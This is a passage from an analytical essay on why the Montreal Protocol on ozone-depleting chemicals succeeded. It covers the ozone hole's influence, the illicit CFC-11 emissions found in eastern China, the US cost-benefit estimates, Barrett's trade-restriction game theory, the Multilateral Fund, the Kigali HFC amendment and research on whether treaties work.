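| September 1987 | Flights over Antarctica still under way | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
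| March 1988 | Hole linked to CFCs; northern losses reported | DuPont announces a phase-out |
| June 1990 | Cause widely accepted | Governments agree in London to end CFC production |

### What people did before there was a hole

In the 1970s people began to give up CFCs because of a theory, which counts against the claim that visible damage produced the treaty. Americans bought 2.9 billion spray cans in 1973. The following year they learned that the gas inside might thin the ozone layer. Solomon, speaking on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, put the predicted loss at about 5% over a century. Many people switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants, encouraged by the slogan "get on the stick". Benedick told an audience of physicists in 2001 that these choices destroyed the American market for CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, before the federal government had regulated them.

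Governments also acted early. Congress held hearings before the end of 1974, and a White House task force recommended in 1975 that agencies begin preparing restrictions. Oregon banned CFC spray cans, and New York required a warning label. The federal ban followed in 1978, as a precaution against ozone loss that nobody had observed. Sweden decided on a ban at about the same time, and Canada and Norway followed. The European Community chose a weaker measure in 1980, asking its members to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30% from the 1976 level.

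A 1977 amendment to the US Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. Benedick thought this low threshold was important because the government did not have to prove that CFCs had already done harm.

The spray-can bans are weaker evidence of how governments make harder choices. The same governments waited another decade to restrict CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, where cheap substitutes were still lacking. Theory was enough to end a use of CFCs that people could easily do without, but governments may have needed something more alarming before they would restrict more valuable uses.

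Solomon gives the measured collapse of Antarctic ozone as her example of "perceptible", one of her "Three P's". Yet she also doubts that anything would have been done about ozone if Americans had not already turned away from spray cans. At that time the danger was personal, because it involved skin cancer, and the remedy was practical, but nobody could yet perceive any damage.

The forecasts governments relied on were also unstable. When the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of future ozone loss in the early 1980s, some members of Congress used the change to argue against regulation. Interest in the issue had faded by then. The *New York Times* ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982, and ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that in every other year between 1977 and 1985, according to Dialogue Earth. Governments still kept negotiating, and they adopted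 the Vienna Convention two months before the British paper appeared. They had also asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare for a protocol, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

### What the hole changed

Most histories nevertheless present the hole as a major reason for the treaty. According to the press release for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, the negotiations lacked "any real urgency" until the hole came as a shock in 1985. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, published by the IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN environmental talks, also says the hole spurred the agreement.

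Benedick disagreed. He told the Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole "an anomaly", because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted none worldwide for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. There was no evidence of extra ultraviolet radiation at the surface, and the few existing measurements showed a decrease. He saw the treaty as a preventive measure, in which governments accepted immediate costs to avoid a danger that scientists had not proved.

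Benedick's account agrees with the dates of the main findings. But he was defending his own treaty, and weaker evidence in 1987 would make the negotiators seem more foresighted. His colleague Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the articles on trade and controls, remembered the negotiations differently. In an oral history from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, Reinstein calls the ozone hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". He does not say which decisions it affected, and he was speaking many years later, when the hole had become the usual explanation for the treaty.

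The two accounts are compatible if the hole influenced politicians and the public more than it influenced the technical work. Negotiators could leave Antarctica out of their calculations while ministers at home worried about it. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". They think the image attracted attention that a declining trend would never have received.

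The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, tried to explain why. Most people know little science and have no strong reason to learn more, so they understand a new danger most easily through what Ungar calls "bridging metaphors", which liken it to something familiar. A hole in a shield that lets in harmful rays needs almost no explanation, especially for people who have seen a spaceship lose its shields in a film. The hole also created a "hot crisis", his term for a sense of immediate and concrete risk that affects everyday life, such as whether to sit in the sun. He argues that climate change had neither advantage.

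Ungar's theory explains why the hole was easy to understand, but not how much it affected the treaty. A US poll from December 1987 and January 1988 suggests that its effect on public opinion was limited. Ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents said they were seriously concerned about it. The poll was taken after the signing, so it doesn't measure opinion during the talks, but newspapers had been writing about the hole for two years by then, and concern should have been at least as high as before. However, a ranking can understate an issue's importance, since almost half the population is a large group even if more people worry about tap water.

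An episode from the spring of 1987 suggests that public concern about ozone mattered because it made the problem embarrassing to ignore, even if ozone was not most voters' main concern. Opponents of controls within the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position, arguing among other things that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Newspapers and members of Congress ridiculed the idea. According to Benedick, this reaction helped bring the dispute to President Reagan, who decided in favour of strong controls.

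American ambitions rose after the discovery. Meadows reported that in November 1986 the United States stopped asking for a worldwide ban on spray cans and proposed a 95% cut in all CFC production. But CFC production was also growing again, DuPont and the industry's lobby group had accepted an international limit that September, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had forced the EPA to set a date for deciding on new rules. The hole probably made the treaty come sooner and go further, but it cannot have started a process that was already under way when the readings were published. Nobody can separate its effect on the 50% cut from those of the other changes.

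Measurements had a clearer influence on the complete phase-out. The panel's report and the flight results showed that the models behind the 1987 agreement had underestimated the danger. Scientists calculated that holding chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic hole permanent, so a 50% cut in CFCs could not be enough. Governments that had resisted stronger controls found it hard to keep resisting.

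### How much time governments had

Governments could begin with inadequate cuts because chlorine accumulated slowly. Benedick gives chlorine's natural concentration over Antarctica as 0.6 parts per billion. The concentration had reached about 2 parts per billion by the early 1970s and 3 by the time of the treaty. He describes 2 parts per billion as a threshold below which chlorine had no effect on ozone.

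Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, described a steep curve instead. He told Astrid Gräslund in *Interview with Paul Crutzen* (2000) that the rate of ozone destruction in the hole depends on the square of the active chlorine. The main reaction there needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide to meet, so doubling their number makes four times as many meetings. If active chlorine rises in proportion to the total, the rate compared with natural conditions is:

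(2 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 11 at 2 parts per billion

(3 ÷ 0.6)² = 25 at 3 parts per billion

Crutzen put the peak at six times the natural level, which makes the rate 36 times as high. A curve like this can look like a threshold because the early losses are too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what delay cost. Chlorine rose by 1 part per billion in about 15 years, or 0.07 a year. In the three years between the Montreal agreement and the London one, it would have risen by about 0.2, and the rate of destruction by about 14%:

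(3.2 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1.14

This did real but limited harm. In parts of the Antarctic stratosphere almost all the ozone was already disappearing each spring, so more chlorine could do little further harm there. Elsewhere, three more years of emissions meant somewhat thinner ozone for several decades. Governments had time to sign a weak agreement, learn that it was weak and replace it. The treaty's rules made this easier by requiring regular scientific reviews.

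The damage to the ozone layer was also reversible. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen, and the Antarctic hole fills in every summer when the vortex breaks up. Once the chlorine is gone, the ozone can return. González and Zaelke (2025) write in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that of nine planetary systems whose limits scientists track, the ozone layer is the only one that people have endangered and then set on course for recovery.

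Ozone depletion is reversible, but only slowly. Crutzen explained in the interview that CFCs are far too diluted to remove from the air, and that the energy needed would create a carbon dioxide problem. Governments can only wait for the gases to break down. The harm to people cannot be reversed, since a recovery of the ozone layer in 2066 would not help someone who dies of skin cancer in 2040.

Nobody in 1987 could be sure there was this much time. Chlorine rose slowly, but ozone over Halley Bay fell from apparently normal levels by more than a third in about ten years, and no model had predicted it. Scientists had thought Antarctica would be one of the last places where ozone was in danger. If a similar unexpected loss had occurred in the northern stratosphere, the first cuts would have looked recklessly small.

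### Crutzen's bromine case

The time available depended on chemistry that nobody had considered when choosing CFCs. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) asked what would have happened if the industry had developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine.

Chlorine does its worst damage over Antarctica because only cold air and cloud particles release it from stable compounds on a large scale. Bromine's compounds are much less stable, so sunlight keeps a large part of it active everywhere. Crutzen estimated that an atom of bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as an atom of chlorine. More recent scientific assessments use a figure of about 60.

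Crutzen thought that with bromine in place of chlorine, the world would have faced a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s. Molina and Rowland did not publish their theory until 1974, and the instruments that later identified the cause did not yet exist. Scientists would probably have seen ozone collapse before they could explain it. Nobody had thought about what either element would do in the stratosphere, so he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

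The luck was perhaps not quite as great as he suggests. Bromine is rarer and more expensive than chlorine, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to prefer CFCs for cheap products such as spray cans. They also made halons, which contain bromine, but in far smaller amounts. Still, it was luck that the cheaper element was also the less harmful one. Safety tests would not have caught the difference, since CFCs passed every test that industry applied to them.

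Crutzen also noted how much depended on a few people who kept measuring ozone in Antarctica year after year. Without them, he thought, the discovery might have come much later and governments would have felt less urgency. According to Benedick, the British government stopped financing the Antarctic work in 1985, while it still opposed strong controls, and American chemical companies funded it instead because they wanted the uncertainty resolved. Even without this work, NASA's scientists would probably have found the hole within a year or two, because they were already examining their flagged readings. That delay would have mattered less in Antarctica than in Crutzen's bromine world, where it could have done great harm.

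### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Atmospheric measurements can also show whether countries are keeping to the treaty. Governments report their own production, and a factory that breaks the rules will not appear in those reports, but the gas it makes ends up in the air. The most serious test came after 2012, when CFC-11 production should have stopped everywhere.

Scientists can calculate emissions from the amount in the atmosphere because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Suppose that the air holds 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses 2% of it a year, or 112,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 58,000 tonnes, new emissions must have replaced the rest:

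112,000 − 58,000 = 54,000 tonnes

Some emissions were expected, since old refrigerators and insulating foam leak for decades. But these should shrink as the old products disappear.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) analysed air samples from remote sites around the world and found that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed sharply after 2012. A simple model indicated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A more detailed model suggested that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

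Two further clues pointed to a new source in the northern hemisphere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had grown, which changes in the stratosphere alone could not easily explain. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases that the wind carried from eastern Asia. Leaks from old products were an unlikely source, because countries would have had to start destroying old buildings and refrigerators much faster.

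*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China. The researchers used frequent measurements from Gosan, on a South Korean island, and Hateruma, an island in southern Japan. CFC-11 concentrations at these stations jumped when the wind blew from certain parts of China, and the researchers used wind models to estimate which emissions would best reproduce the jumps. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from elsewhere, since few other industrial regions had stations close enough to detect their emissions.

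In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers to find out who was using CFC-11, a banned chemical, and why. Air samples could not show this. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which made good insulation and was cheaper than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. The treaty's limits on HCFCs had made that alternative scarcer. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected thousands of companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible.

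Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated that global emissions dropped from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their average before the rise. Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level or lower. The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked, but atmospheric measurements alone cannot show which of the two made the manufacturers stop. Some of the illegal CFC-11 remains in insulation and will leak out over the coming decades.

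The first published report of the rise came about five years after it began. That was soon enough for a gas that does its damage over half a century, but it would be slow for a more immediate danger. Two monitoring stations also happened to be downwind of the factories, which helped. In the global South, where stations are still scarce, a similar source could take longer to find.

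## What governments stood to gain, and what the treaty's rules added

Atmospheric measurements can expose a country that breaks the treaty, but they do not explain why almost every government joined it or why most have obeyed it. Some scholars think the rich countries had so much to gain that they needed little persuading. Others give more credit to the treaty's rules, which made membership attractive even to governments that cared little about ozone. The disagreement matters because negotiators can copy the treaty's rules more easily than its circumstances.

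### What the United States expected to gain

The EPA's forecasts are the best evidence that governments faced an easy problem. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) uses them to argue that the United States supported the treaty mainly because it expected a very good return. The agency compared what would happen if only the United States made the cuts agreed in Montreal with what would happen if the other countries made them too. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

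| Effect on the United States | It acts alone | Other countries act too |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these figures, each dollar spent on the cuts would bring Americans about $65 in benefits even if no other country acted, and $170 if the others did too. Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The United States had no reason to cheat on the agreement, because it would have gained from following the terms even alone.

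But acting alone, the United States would only have delayed the damage. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, it expected losses of 50%, 49% and 1.2% respectively. By then, growing emissions elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all the benefit of the American cuts. The United States therefore had equally good reasons to cut CFCs at once and to bring in other countries.

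The benefits come mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million such deaths among Americans by 2165 if CFCs remained uncontrolled, and 200,000 if countries halved their use. It gave each death a value in dollars and then discounted it, counting a future benefit for less than a present one. The choice of discount rate has an enormous effect over such a long period. At 2% a year, a benefit worth $1 million in 2087 was worth about $138,000 in 1987:

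1,000,000 ÷ 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 138,000

At 6% it was worth only about $2,900. Sunstein accepts that the EPA's use of a low rate may show some generosity towards future Americans as well as self-interest.

A shorter period gives a less dramatic result. Sunstein builds on a 1997 Canadian study to estimate the effects on the whole world up to 2060. His estimate is 333,500 skin cancer deaths avoided, with total benefits of about $1.1 trillion, or roughly five times the costs of $235 billion. The EPA's calculation also assumed that CFC use would keep growing for a century while ozone disappeared, and the agency had an interest in a large number because it wanted controls. But even if its estimate of the benefits were 60 times too high, the United States would still have come out ahead by acting alone. The figures are good evidence that the cuts were worth making, but not of the size of the gain.

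Similar estimates influenced the American decision. In 1987 the White House budget office opposed strict controls, while the EPA wanted them. Sunstein quotes the chief American negotiator, Benedick, who called a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers a "major break" in this dispute. The council concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, whether it used the industry's cost figures or the EPA's.

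The national-interest explanation works less well for Europe. The British and the French were also at risk of skin cancer, yet their governments wanted no more than a freeze. Sunstein suggests that they may not have understood their own costs and benefits. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a response to his argument, argues more generally that a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its government will do. ICI, for example, had far more at stake in Britain's CFC exports than any one member of the public had in the ozone layer. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, also questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough for such comparisons. A large national benefit made American support more likely, but it did not guarantee any government's support.

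Many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required, which Sunstein takes as more evidence of self-interest. He admits that they might not have done so if they hadn't expected a treaty. Governments of poorer countries needed some other reason to join. Many had more urgent problems, and they had less to gain, partly because skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with pale skin.

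### Why joining paid once others had joined

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the economist Scott Barrett calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", since ozone loss harmed every country and replacing CFCs cost little by comparison. But he also writes that the problem looks easy "only in hindsight", and he credits much of the treaty's success to its design, above all its restrictions on trade with non-parties.

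Parties first had to stop importing CFCs and halons from countries outside the treaty. From 1993 they also had to stop exporting these chemicals to those countries and refuse products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but experts found this impractical and the parties never adopted it. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it was meeting the treaty's limits.

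A simplified example shows how such rules change the decision to join. Suppose there are 101 similar countries, and giving up CFCs costs each of them 10 units but brings 2 units of benefit to every country, including itself. If all of them act, each receives 202 units of benefit at a cost of 10. But a country's own action brings it only 2 of those units, so it is 8 units better off staying out whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

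Now suppose that members stop trading in CFCs and refrigerators with non-members, and that this trade is worth 0.2 units to a country for each of its partners. If *n* of the other 100 countries have joined, a country that stays out loses its trade with those *n*. A country that joins loses its trade with the remaining 100 − *n* and also bears the net cost of 8. Its gain from joining is:

0.2*n* − 0.2(100 − *n*) − 8 = 0.4*n* − 28

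Joining therefore pays once more than 70 of the others have joined.

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining (8 plus lost trade) | Cost of staying out (lost trade) | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 0 | −28 |
| 20 | 24 | 4 | −20 |
| 70 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | 20 | +12 |

Without the trade rule, the last column would be −8 in every row. With it, there are two stable outcomes, in which either nobody joins or everybody does. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, compares this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing, as when drivers choose a side of the road. This helps because, according to lecture slides by Barrett (2016), the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination.

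A trade rule alone does not bring in enough countries to make joining a treaty worthwhile. In the example, the first countries to join do much worse than they would have without the rule. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, warn that linking trade to a shared problem creates a coordination game "at best". The negotiators in Montreal reduced the risk to early members by delaying the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Real countries also differ in size, and an exporter that lost the American market would suffer far more than one that lost a small market.

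A government that expects a large benefit from cutting CFCs, like the one the EPA estimated for the United States, has a reason to join early, and each early member makes it more costly for the rest to stay out. A few countries with a strong interest in protecting the ozone layer could therefore bring in many others with a weak one. If Barrett is right, the American benefit and the trade rules each made the other more effective, so nobody can say how much of the treaty's success was due to either one.

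Threats to restrict trade are often empty, because carrying them out also hurts the country that made them. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because of leakage, the movement of production to countries without limits. If members had continued to buy CFCs from outsiders, their own producers would have lost business and the ozone layer would have benefited little. Members therefore had good reason to close their markets even if this persuaded no other country to join.

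According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. That makes their influence hard to measure, because they would also have gone unused if countries had complied without the threat. In the 1990s, Russia warned that it would not comply on time. Barrett reports that the other parties threatened to restrict Russia's trade, more by implication than openly, and that the threat worked. But Russia also received foreign money to close its CFC factories, so the threat was not its only incentive to comply. The restrictions may also have broken the world trade rule against discriminating between countries, although no government had complained about them when Barrett wrote in the late 1990s.

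### The bargain with India and China

India and China had the strongest bargaining position of the countries that stayed out at first. They pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of its CFCs. They could also undo much of what the others achieved. The 1987 agreement allowed developing countries to increase their consumption to 0.3 kilograms per person during their ten-year grace period. India and China had about two billion people between them, so they could have consumed:

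2,000,000,000 × 0.3 kg = 600,000 tonnes a year

That is about half of what the whole world consumed in 1986, and it would have been legal.

Poor countries were given a grace period because they had done little to cause the problem, but it also gave them time to become more dependent on CFCs. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory analysis, argues that the delay made the agreement less stable. Anyone who built a CFC factory during those ten years would have had a reason to oppose the later cuts.

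India and China wanted money and technology. India feared it would have to depend on foreign companies for substitutes, while Western governments worried about their companies' patents, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). In London in 1990, the rich countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund and to help transfer the best available substitutes. The fund pays the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory would cost $5 million with CFCs and $6 million without them, the fund can pay the additional $1 million.

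The fund began with $160 million for three years and the promise of another $80 million if India and China joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By November 2023 donors had contributed $5 billion, or roughly $150 million a year. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that spends the money. Each decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in both groups, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone.

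In the payoff example, a fund that paid the whole cost of 10 would change the gain from joining to 0.4*n* − 18. Joining would then be worthwhile once 45 other countries had joined, instead of 70. The fund and the trade restrictions therefore work together, and it is hard to tell which persuaded China. The Stimson Center says the fund attracted China. Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia University, gives more weight to trade in *Fixing the Climate* (Barbera and Sabel, 2023), an interview with the sociologist Filippo Barbera. He says that the Chinese were divided, partly because they had recently invested in factories to make the chemicals, and that the decisive argument for joining was that China could not otherwise export refrigerators to rich countries.

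The dates fit both accounts. The trade restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, but neither country joined until the fund was agreed, and both did so soon afterward. But the ban on products containing CFCs was due to begin in 1993, so the threat to exporters was also growing. Barrett adds that sanctions against poor countries would have looked unfair without compensation. He also notes that the fund gave each rich country a new incentive to let the others pay.

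In the late 1990s, DeSombre thought that large developing countries might still refuse to give up CFCs when their grace period ended (*The experience of the Montreal Protocol*). She considered this a greater danger than the thriving black market in CFCs. Governments in developing countries did phase out CFCs by 2010, although some Chinese manufacturers later went back to using CFC-11 illegally.

### Learning what was possible

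Trade restrictions and money can explain why governments joined, but not how they knew what limits to promise. The negotiators dealt with this uncertainty by making the limits easy to revise. The parties review them at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technologies and their costs. The experts do not represent governments or companies, and they set out options without recommending a policy. The technology panel recruits many of its members from industry, because much of what engineers know about new products has not appeared in scientific journals.

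When a panel reports that users can manage without a chemical sooner than expected, the parties can bring the chemical's deadline forward by adjustment. They try to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote. A government that objects can escape the change only by leaving the treaty, which would expose it to the trade restrictions. By 1998, according to Barrett, the parties had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times.

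Sabel and Victor, in a 2022 book also called *Fixing the Climate*, argue that this process of learning was the real cause of the treaty's success. Sabel told Barbera that people wrongly attribute the success to mature science and strict targets. When the treaty was negotiated, he said, experts thought they could, with their best efforts, find substitutes for about half of the products harming the ozone layer. The parties discovered how to replace the rest by bringing together people with practical knowledge of each use.

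A regulator does not know how quickly an industry can change, and companies that have a better idea may say nothing because an honest answer could lead to stricter rules. Sabel's solution is what he calls a penalty default, an outcome that everyone involved wants to avoid and that will follow if they do not cooperate. The regulator threatens a demanding rule but offers to revise it as evidence comes in. Silence then becomes risky for a company, because a competitor may first persuade the regulator to adopt a standard that suits the competitor's technology.

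The approaching end of production threatened users of CFCs. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* points out that users without an alternative could apply for an exemption. But the exemptions were small and temporary, and an impartial technical body reviewed them, so users still had a reason to keep looking for alternatives.

This account fits the history of electronics cleaning and halons, where users found solutions that the chemical companies had not offered. It fits methyl bromide less well, because the producers on the expert committee had no substitute to sell and growers used the exemptions to gain time. Expert panels seem to work best when enough of their members stand to gain from finding an answer. In *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, Battistoni welcomes Sabel and Victor's vision of experimentation but is concerned that the ozone treaty is their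 main example, and asks why its lessons have not advanced climate goals in the past three decades.

Sabel and Victor's argument also depends on Barrett's. The panels helped keep the treaty's deadlines achievable, but companies would have had less reason to share what they knew if they could have escaped the deadlines by moving production to a country outside the treaty. Trade restrictions helped make this hard to do. Sabel acknowledges that a penalty is weaker when companies have other markets to sell in, though he expects ambitious exporters to want access to the richest ones.

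### The Kigali test

Each country stood to benefit greatly from phasing out CFCs, and the treaty's rules were well designed, so the phase-out alone cannot show whether the rules would have worked without that benefit. The Kigali Amendment is a better test because limiting HFCs prevents few or no skin cancers. It slows warming instead, a benefit that all countries share and that no country can secure alone.

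Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of HFCs, does $50 of damage to the world, and that one country suffers 10% of it. That country gains $5 for each tonne it cuts by itself, so self-interest justifies only the cuts that cost less than $5 a tonne. If it produces a tenth of the world's emissions and every other country cuts in proportion, the world cuts ten tonnes for each tonne the country cuts, and the country gains $50. Other countries also benefited when the United States cut CFCs, but the EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States alone were worth 65 times the cost. No government expected a return that large from cutting HFCs on its own.

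Governments took seven years to negotiate the HFC amendment, finishing on 15 October 2016 after an all-night session, but they agreed to substantial limits. The limits apply to both production and consumption, and each gas counts according to how much it warms the climate. If a treaty of this kind needed a leading country with a large private benefit, governments should have failed to agree on HFCs or agreed on very little.

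| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Arab Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The negotiators reused much of the older agreement. Developing countries again received more time to comply, as well as money from the Multilateral Fund, and those most worried about the cost of air conditioning in hot climates received the longest delay. The amendment also restricts trade in HFCs with countries that do not ratify it, but only from 2033.

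By October 2026, 175 parties with more than 92% of the world's people had ratified the amendment. In a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, the Ozone Secretariat reported that almost all parties had met their first targets. Consumption of HFCs had been growing by 10–15% a year when governments reached the agreement, but world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The fund had approved the first stage of plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each. The secretariat expects the full schedule to avoid 0.1°C of warming by the middle of the century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

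The early record is encouraging, but it does not yet show that governments will make difficult cuts. Most developing countries have only had to freeze their use of HFCs, and India has no limit until 2028. The baseline for most developing countries also depends partly on their consumption from 2020 to 2022, which gave them a reason to consume more in those years. Some of the fall that began in 2023 may reflect the end of that incentive. The secretariat describes progress as uneven and says some uses, such as fire protection in aircraft, still lack fully workable alternatives.

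Industry support is another explanation for the amendment. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerant business, had invested in HFOs, a newer family of refrigerants that break down quickly and cause little warming. Limits on HFCs would enlarge the market for HFOs, much as limits on CFCs had enlarged the market for HFCs. American air conditioner makers also supported the amendment. Congress passed a law to cut HFCs by 85% in December 2020, almost two years before the Senate approved the amendment. The European Union had adopted its own limits in 2014, before countries agreed on the amendment in Kigali.

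These laws show that some governments were willing to cut HFCs without waiting for the rest of the world, even though the climate benefit would be widely shared. These governments did not need a large national benefit to act, probably because the cuts were fairly cheap and some powerful companies expected to profit from them. The trade restrictions cannot have forced the European Union to act in 2014, which also weakens the case for their importance.

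Many countries ratified the amendment even though they had no refrigerant industry to profit from HFOs. They already belonged to a treaty that had an office to collect their reports, experts to advise them and a fund to pay for the change. Some may also have expected foreign manufacturers to stop making equipment for HFCs, which would leave little reason to stay out. The treaty's rules probably did more to bring in these countries than to win over the United States or Europe. Governments agreed on HFCs partly because they could add them to a treaty that already worked, an advantage the negotiators of 1987 did not have.

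## How the ozone treaty compares with other treaties

Few treaties have worked as well as the Montreal Protocol. Reviews of the evidence suggest that most treaties outside trade and finance have had no measurable effect, and that environmental agreements often ease a problem but rarely solve it. Critics are therefore right that the ozone treaty is an unusual success. That doesn't show that ozone was an unusually easy problem, because an unusually good treaty could also explain the success.

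### The largest review of what treaties achieve

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but until 2022 nobody had combined the statistical research on whether they work. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University, led a ten-year project to do so. He reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The final analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered 53 treaties.

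The studies measured very different things, such as tonnes of pollution, numbers of working children and the value of trade. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty:

Z = effect ÷ standard error

If a study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, its Z score is 2. A study that finds a cut of 1%, with a standard error of 0.5 points, also has a Z score of 2. The score therefore measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was. A score of about 2 or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

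Only trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives how many treaties there are in each field and how many of those have an enforcement mechanism, meaning a penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body.

| Field | Treaties analysed | With enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Clear effects in the intended direction |
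| Environment | 5 | 2 | No clear effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No clear effect |

Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them. One of the largest reductions in child labour came from a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

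Among 33 treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of four design features associated with better results. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This seems to support Barrett's view that trade restrictions were essential to the ozone treaty, but the evidence is weak because only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement, and both were environmental. Anything else that set those two apart could explain the result.

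The review also found that treaties negotiated by more countries had smaller effects, perhaps because each additional government can ask for weaker terms. The ozone talks had some of the advantages of a small forum. The political scientist Matthew Paterson told GESDA that the UN Environment Programme fought to keep the negotiations out of the UN General Assembly, since "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200". The parties made the main decisions on CFCs before membership became universal.

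The ozone treaty also seems to differ from the average treaty in the timing of its effects. Studies that measured treaties' effects from the date of signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiations may change what governments do. But governments may also sign when they are already changing course, in which case the measured effects come from earlier decisions rather than the treaty. Research on CFC substitutes did rise soon after the Montreal signing, but the complete phase-out depended on amendments that came years later.

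The review's title, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, overstates its evidence on the environment. Five treaties cannot represent the hundreds of environmental agreements governments have made, and a study with too little data can miss a real effect. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties have either not worked or "have been insufficiently studied". Looking at fewer treaties in greater depth is more useful for a comparison with the ozone treaty.

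### Rating the problem separately from the effort

In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, Miles, Underdal and colleagues (2002) compared 14 international regimes (treaties together with the organisations and practices that grow up around them) to learn why some succeed. This requires judging how hard a problem is without looking at the outcome.

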